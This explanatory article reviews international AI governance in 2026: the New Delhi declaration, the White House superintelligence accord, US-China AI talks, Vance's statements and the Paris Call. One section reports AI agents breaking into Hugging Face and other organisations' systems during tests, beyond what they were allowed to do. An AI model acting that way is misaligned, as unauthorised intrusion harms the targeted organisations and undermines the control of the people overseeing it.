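| AI safety institutes of Canada, Japan, Singapore and South Korea | Unchanged as of December 2025 | – | – |

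## The New Delhi summit and the White House accord of 2026

India, which had co-chaired the Paris summit, hosted the next one in New Delhi in February 2026 and called it the AI Impact Summit. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) notes that it was the first of the series held in the Global South. Delegations came from more than 100 countries, and the heads of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also attended. The organisers chose three guiding ideas (people, planet and progress) and seven themes, including skills, science, energy efficiency and wider access to computing power. An exhibition with over 300 exhibitors ran alongside the meetings. One critic complained in Tech Policy Press that India, like France, had treated the summit mainly as a trade event.

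### What the New Delhi declaration left out

The New Delhi declaration is about as long as the Paris statement. The copy published by the Embassy of India, Belgrade, as *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) does not use the words "safety", "risk" or "catastrophic" in its body. "Security" appears twice, both times in a sentence where the signatories recognise "the importance of security in AI systems" along with "industry-led voluntary measures". "Voluntary" appears ten times.

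On trust, the signatories recognised the development of a Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice that is also voluntary. They did not mention the safety institutes, the companies' safety frameworks or any earlier summit, whereas the Paris signatories had praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits.

India had set up seven working groups to prepare the summit, including one on "safe and trusted AI" and one on "inclusion for social empowerment". In the declaration, these themes became "Secure and Trusted AI" and "Access for Social Empowerment", while the other five kept their names. Both new headings were already in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), the draft that officials in Brussels sent to EU member states on 10 February, before the summit. That draft differs from the final text in little more than spelling and punctuation.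 The documents do not show who asked for the new headings, but by then "safe" and "inclusion" were both awkward words for the US government.

### Why the United States and Britain signed

Both countries that had refused to sign in Paris signed in New Delhi. News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported 88 signatory countries and organisations at the close. The embassy's list has 89: 87 countries, the EU and a UN agency for rural development. Israel, the Philippines and Saudi Arabia, which had signed at Bletchley and Seoul but not in Paris, also signed. The list includes China, Russia, Iran and Cuba too, which suggests that the declaration required little of its signatories.

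Neither the US nor the UK government seems to have explained why it signed in New Delhi. The American decision is fairly easy to understand. In Paris, American officials had reportedly objected to "inclusive and sustainable" AI, to multilateral language and to references to diversity and the environment. The New Delhi signatories still called for international cooperation, but "while respecting national sovereignty". They did not mention the United Nations or use the words "inclusive", "sustainable", "diversity" or "governance". On the environment, they wrote only about energy efficiency and AI's demand for natural resources.

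Britain's signature is harder to reconcile with its ministers' earlier statements. They had said they rejected the Paris statement because it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on national security. The New Delhi declaration mentions neither subject. If those objections had been decisive in 2025, Britain should have refused again. Ministers may have decided that a second refusal was not worth offending India, but the simplest explanation is that the United States was also signing this time.

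The American government was no more interested in the summits' earlier purpose than before. In early February, Bengio and his co-authors published the second International AI Safety Report, and TIME reported on 3 February that the United States had withheld its support. About two weeks later, the United States endorsed a declaration that mentions no specific risks. Tech Policy Press reported that the American delegation had come to New Delhi with an agenda of "domination" rather than cooperation, and saw AI as a race against China. The declaration consisted of voluntary projects, so it did not interfere with that agenda.

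Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027, and the United Arab Emirates is due to follow in 2028. The Geneva meeting is listed as the "AI Summit", with no theme in its name so far.

### Agents that broke into other companies' systems

The New Delhi wording soon looked dated. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, according to the Anadolu Agency.

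Neither criminals nor a hostile state had directed these agents, so the incidents did not fit well under "AI security" as governments had been using the term. They were much closer to what the Bletchley signatories had called "unintended issues of control".

The US government was already moving towards some oversight, mainly because of cyberattacks. In June Trump had ordered a voluntary system for officials to examine frontier models before release (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). In early August the White House met the leading companies to clear up confusion about the rules. Nolan reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) that the government did not publish the result and that smaller AI developers were unhappy.

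### The accord of 29 September

On 29 September Trump and six companies signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes four layers of checks that each company agreed to set up:

- internal controls during training and deployment, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and meant to stop models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways;
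- an internal team to verify that the controls work and to fix problems;
- an independent outside auditor to assess the same controls;
- an independent committee of the board of directors to read the audit reports and make sure the company acts on them.

The first layer covers accidents as well as misuse. CAISI's June 2025 tasks concentrated on weapons, cyberattacks and foreign adversaries, but the accord also covers a company's own model doing something nobody told it to do. The White House later described these controls as monitoring "the alignment of models", a term governments had also used at Bletchley.

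The accord is stronger than the Seoul commitments in one respect, because an outsider would check each company's controls. But the Seoul text included a duty to publish and a level of risk at which a company would have to stop. Neither law firm's summary of the accord mentions either, so the accord looks weaker on those points.

Trump called the arrangement "tremendous self-policing" and "morally binding". It has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Baker Botts, and does not appear to cover the rest of the industry. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the White House was considering whether to turn the accord into binding regulation, and Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) mentioned that a federal law could follow.

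Supporters of light regulation were fairly satisfied. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, wrote for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that the accord was in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation but left other questions about frontier AI unanswered. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, saw a "giant loophole" and asked who would audit the auditors. Her firm sells AI audits, so she has an interest in official rules about who may do the work, but her question is a good one. Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, though the law sets standards for those auditors and regulators can punish bad ones.

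Crowell & Moring thought the accord took the White House "in the other direction" from its June order. The June system let government officials look at models before release, while the accord relies on people the companies hire. But both are voluntary, and the accord did not repeal the June system.

Trump saw no conflict between the accord and rapid AI development. Three days before he signed it, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and on the day he signed, he vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to CBS News and the Associated Press. The accord is consistent with this, since it contains no request that companies slow down, only that they monitor their models and repair faults. The difficulty will come when an auditor finds a fault that a company can't fix quickly. A board could then hold the model back, but the accord leaves that decision to the company.

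### The deadlines and the FTC investigation

Officials met the companies again on 3 December to set dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), a copy of a Reuters report, the companies agreed that by 31 December they would form the internal teams, hire outside auditors "to monitor model safety", and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place. Minimum standards for those controls would follow by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then.

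The phrase "model safety" is notable in a White House statement because the administration had taken "safety" out of the name of its testing institute eighteen months earlier. The timetable is less impressive, since auditors could start work a month before there is a minimum standard for them to audit against. The standards are also "internal", which suggests that each company will write its own. Letting companies set their own thresholds was also the main weakness of what they promised at Seoul.

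The companies may face more pressure from existing law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer-protection rules, has opened an investigation into several leading AI companies. Baker Botts expects the agency to compel executives to testify and hand over documents. The FTC has treated broken privacy promises as deception, and it could in principle do the same with broken promises made under the accord. That would make the voluntary text partly enforceable, but only after a company broke a promise and only if the government chose to act.

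The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that Trump announced on 4 October. The group is to study how existing liability law applies to AI companies and to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about the start of February 2027. Ferguson has warned that large companies may use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep out competitors, the same argument Vance made in Paris.

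Some members of Congress want much stronger measures. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported that the Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence after Meta's chief AI officer warned in November that people might lose control of self-improving systems. Her proposal would be binding if enacted, but it is the opposite of what the president has promised.

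### Talks with China

Four days before the accord, the United States announced two agreements that followed a meeting between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) described them as a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement. CBS News called the incident channel an "AI safety channel", but neither government put "safety" in its name for the dialogue.

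The incident channel may be more useful than the dialogue. After a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, a government could easily mistake a runaway agent for a deliberate attack by a rival, and a quick message might prevent retaliation. Direct talks with Beijing on AI are a change from Paris, where Vance said that working with authoritarian regimes was never worthwhile in the long term. Ó hÉigeartaigh had expected such contact to need an intermediary like Singapore.

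The two governments planned another exchange by November, but it is unclear whether it took place. That month Trump, Xi and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen. It did not include AI among its four areas of cooperation, which KBC's *China, US, and Russia agree on four-point framework for global stability* lists as UN reform, energy security, nuclear risk and state sovereignty.

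### What Vance has said since Paris

Vance talked about the dangers of AI more often in late 2026 than he had in Paris. In early September he said he saw some "spiritual dark energy" around the technology (Lotz, 2026, *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI*). But he remained hostile to regulation that AI companies asked for, and in mid-September he called it a "Trojan horse" (Sunil, 2026, *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*).

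Vance explained this in an interview with the New York Post, which Arvinte (2026) summarised in *Vance pune capăt nebuniei cu „AI care va distruge omenirea”*. He asked whether the companies wanted rules that would shield them from antitrust law and let them behave like a cartel. He said he had seen no evidence that AI would destroy human life and was much more worried about the slow erosion of privacy. He also feared greater economic inequality, and he was willing to work with companies to reduce risks.

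Vance's argument about incumbents was stronger than in February 2025, when most large AI companies were resisting safety rules. By September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were all asking for closer government oversight. Amodei had also just proposed, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that companies coordinate the speed of AI development, which might well require protection from antitrust law. But a danger can be real even if a company has a selfish reason to warn about it, and Vance did not need to trust a forecast to take the July break-ins seriously, because they had already happened.

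After the meeting on the accord, Vance again dismissed the idea that AI would become "Skynet", the machine that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. But he accepted that the most powerful models already posed significant cybersecurity risks, according to IANS's *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance* (2026). He preferred to rely on product liability, which lets people sue over harm from a faulty product, before creating new regulation. Liability covers accidents, which he had ignored in Paris, but it works best when the harm is small enough for a company to pay for, so it offers little protection against the catastrophes discussed at Bletchley.

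On 1 December Vance told students at Samford University in Alabama that "man must be in control of the robots, not the other way around". He was mostly talking about censorship, and he asked Congress to protect free speech "in the age of superintelligence", according to The New Republic's *JD Vance Says Robots Are Threatening Free Speech in Bizarre Address*. Out of context, the remark about robots could be read as a warning about loss of control. The article wrongly treats the speech as his first defence of free speech in connection with AI. In Paris he had already named censorship as one of two threats to the AI revolution.

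He was gloomier about work than he had been in Paris, where he had promised workers higher productivity and a seat at the table. CNews' *Вице-президент США* (2026) reports him saying that robots would not take every job but could turn Americans into wage slaves in their own country. He still expected AI to bring great prosperity, and he said the outcome would depend on what Americans decided.

### Macron's second Paris text

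France made the clearest return to the term "AI safety". On 9 November 2026, Macron held a remote meeting with governments and companies, after which the Élysée published the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Twenty-one months earlier, he had presided over the Paris summit, whose statement mentioned safety mainly as something earlier summits had dealt with.

The table adds word counts for the two 2026 declarations to the earlier counts, using the same method. The figures for the Paris Call come from the copy that the Government of the Netherlands published as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

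| Text | Safety | Risk | Security | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley declaration, November 2023 | 12 | 18 | 1 | 1 |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | 4 | 12 | 2 | 0 |

The two Paris texts use "safety" equally often but in very different ways. Signatories of the Paris Call committed to "rigorous safety standards" supervised by national authorities. They named misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as risks from "model misalignment, including loss of control". The companies promised to build mechanisms to shut down their models, including during training and internal use, which is when the July break-ins took place. Governments offered confidential channels for whistleblowers. Signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive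 results of their evaluations, as Bouverot had recommended before the 2025 summit.

Far fewer governments signed this text than the New Delhi declaration. The Dutch copy lists nine: Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. The United States, China and India are not among them. Britain was missing from the first list, in Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), but the text was still open to new signatures and Britain had joined by the next day. Signing this text fits the reasons Britain gave for refusing to sign in February 2025 much better than signing the New Delhi declaration does, and this time Britain signed without the United States.

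Anthropic and OpenAI signed both the Paris Call and the White House accord. Microsoft and Mistral signed only the Paris Call, while Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed only the accord. Bengio's research organisation, LawZero, was among the civil society groups that endorsed the Paris Call.

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the French safety group CeSIA said the call lacked enforcement power. *International security of the AI* (Libnanews, 2026) found no timetable or penalties in the French announcement. Andy Burnham, now Britain's prime minister, offered the AI Security Institute's expertise and wanted AI high on the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported closer technical cooperation but stressed that countries could take different approaches to monitoring models. Each national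 authority will therefore determine how strict the "rigorous safety standards" are.
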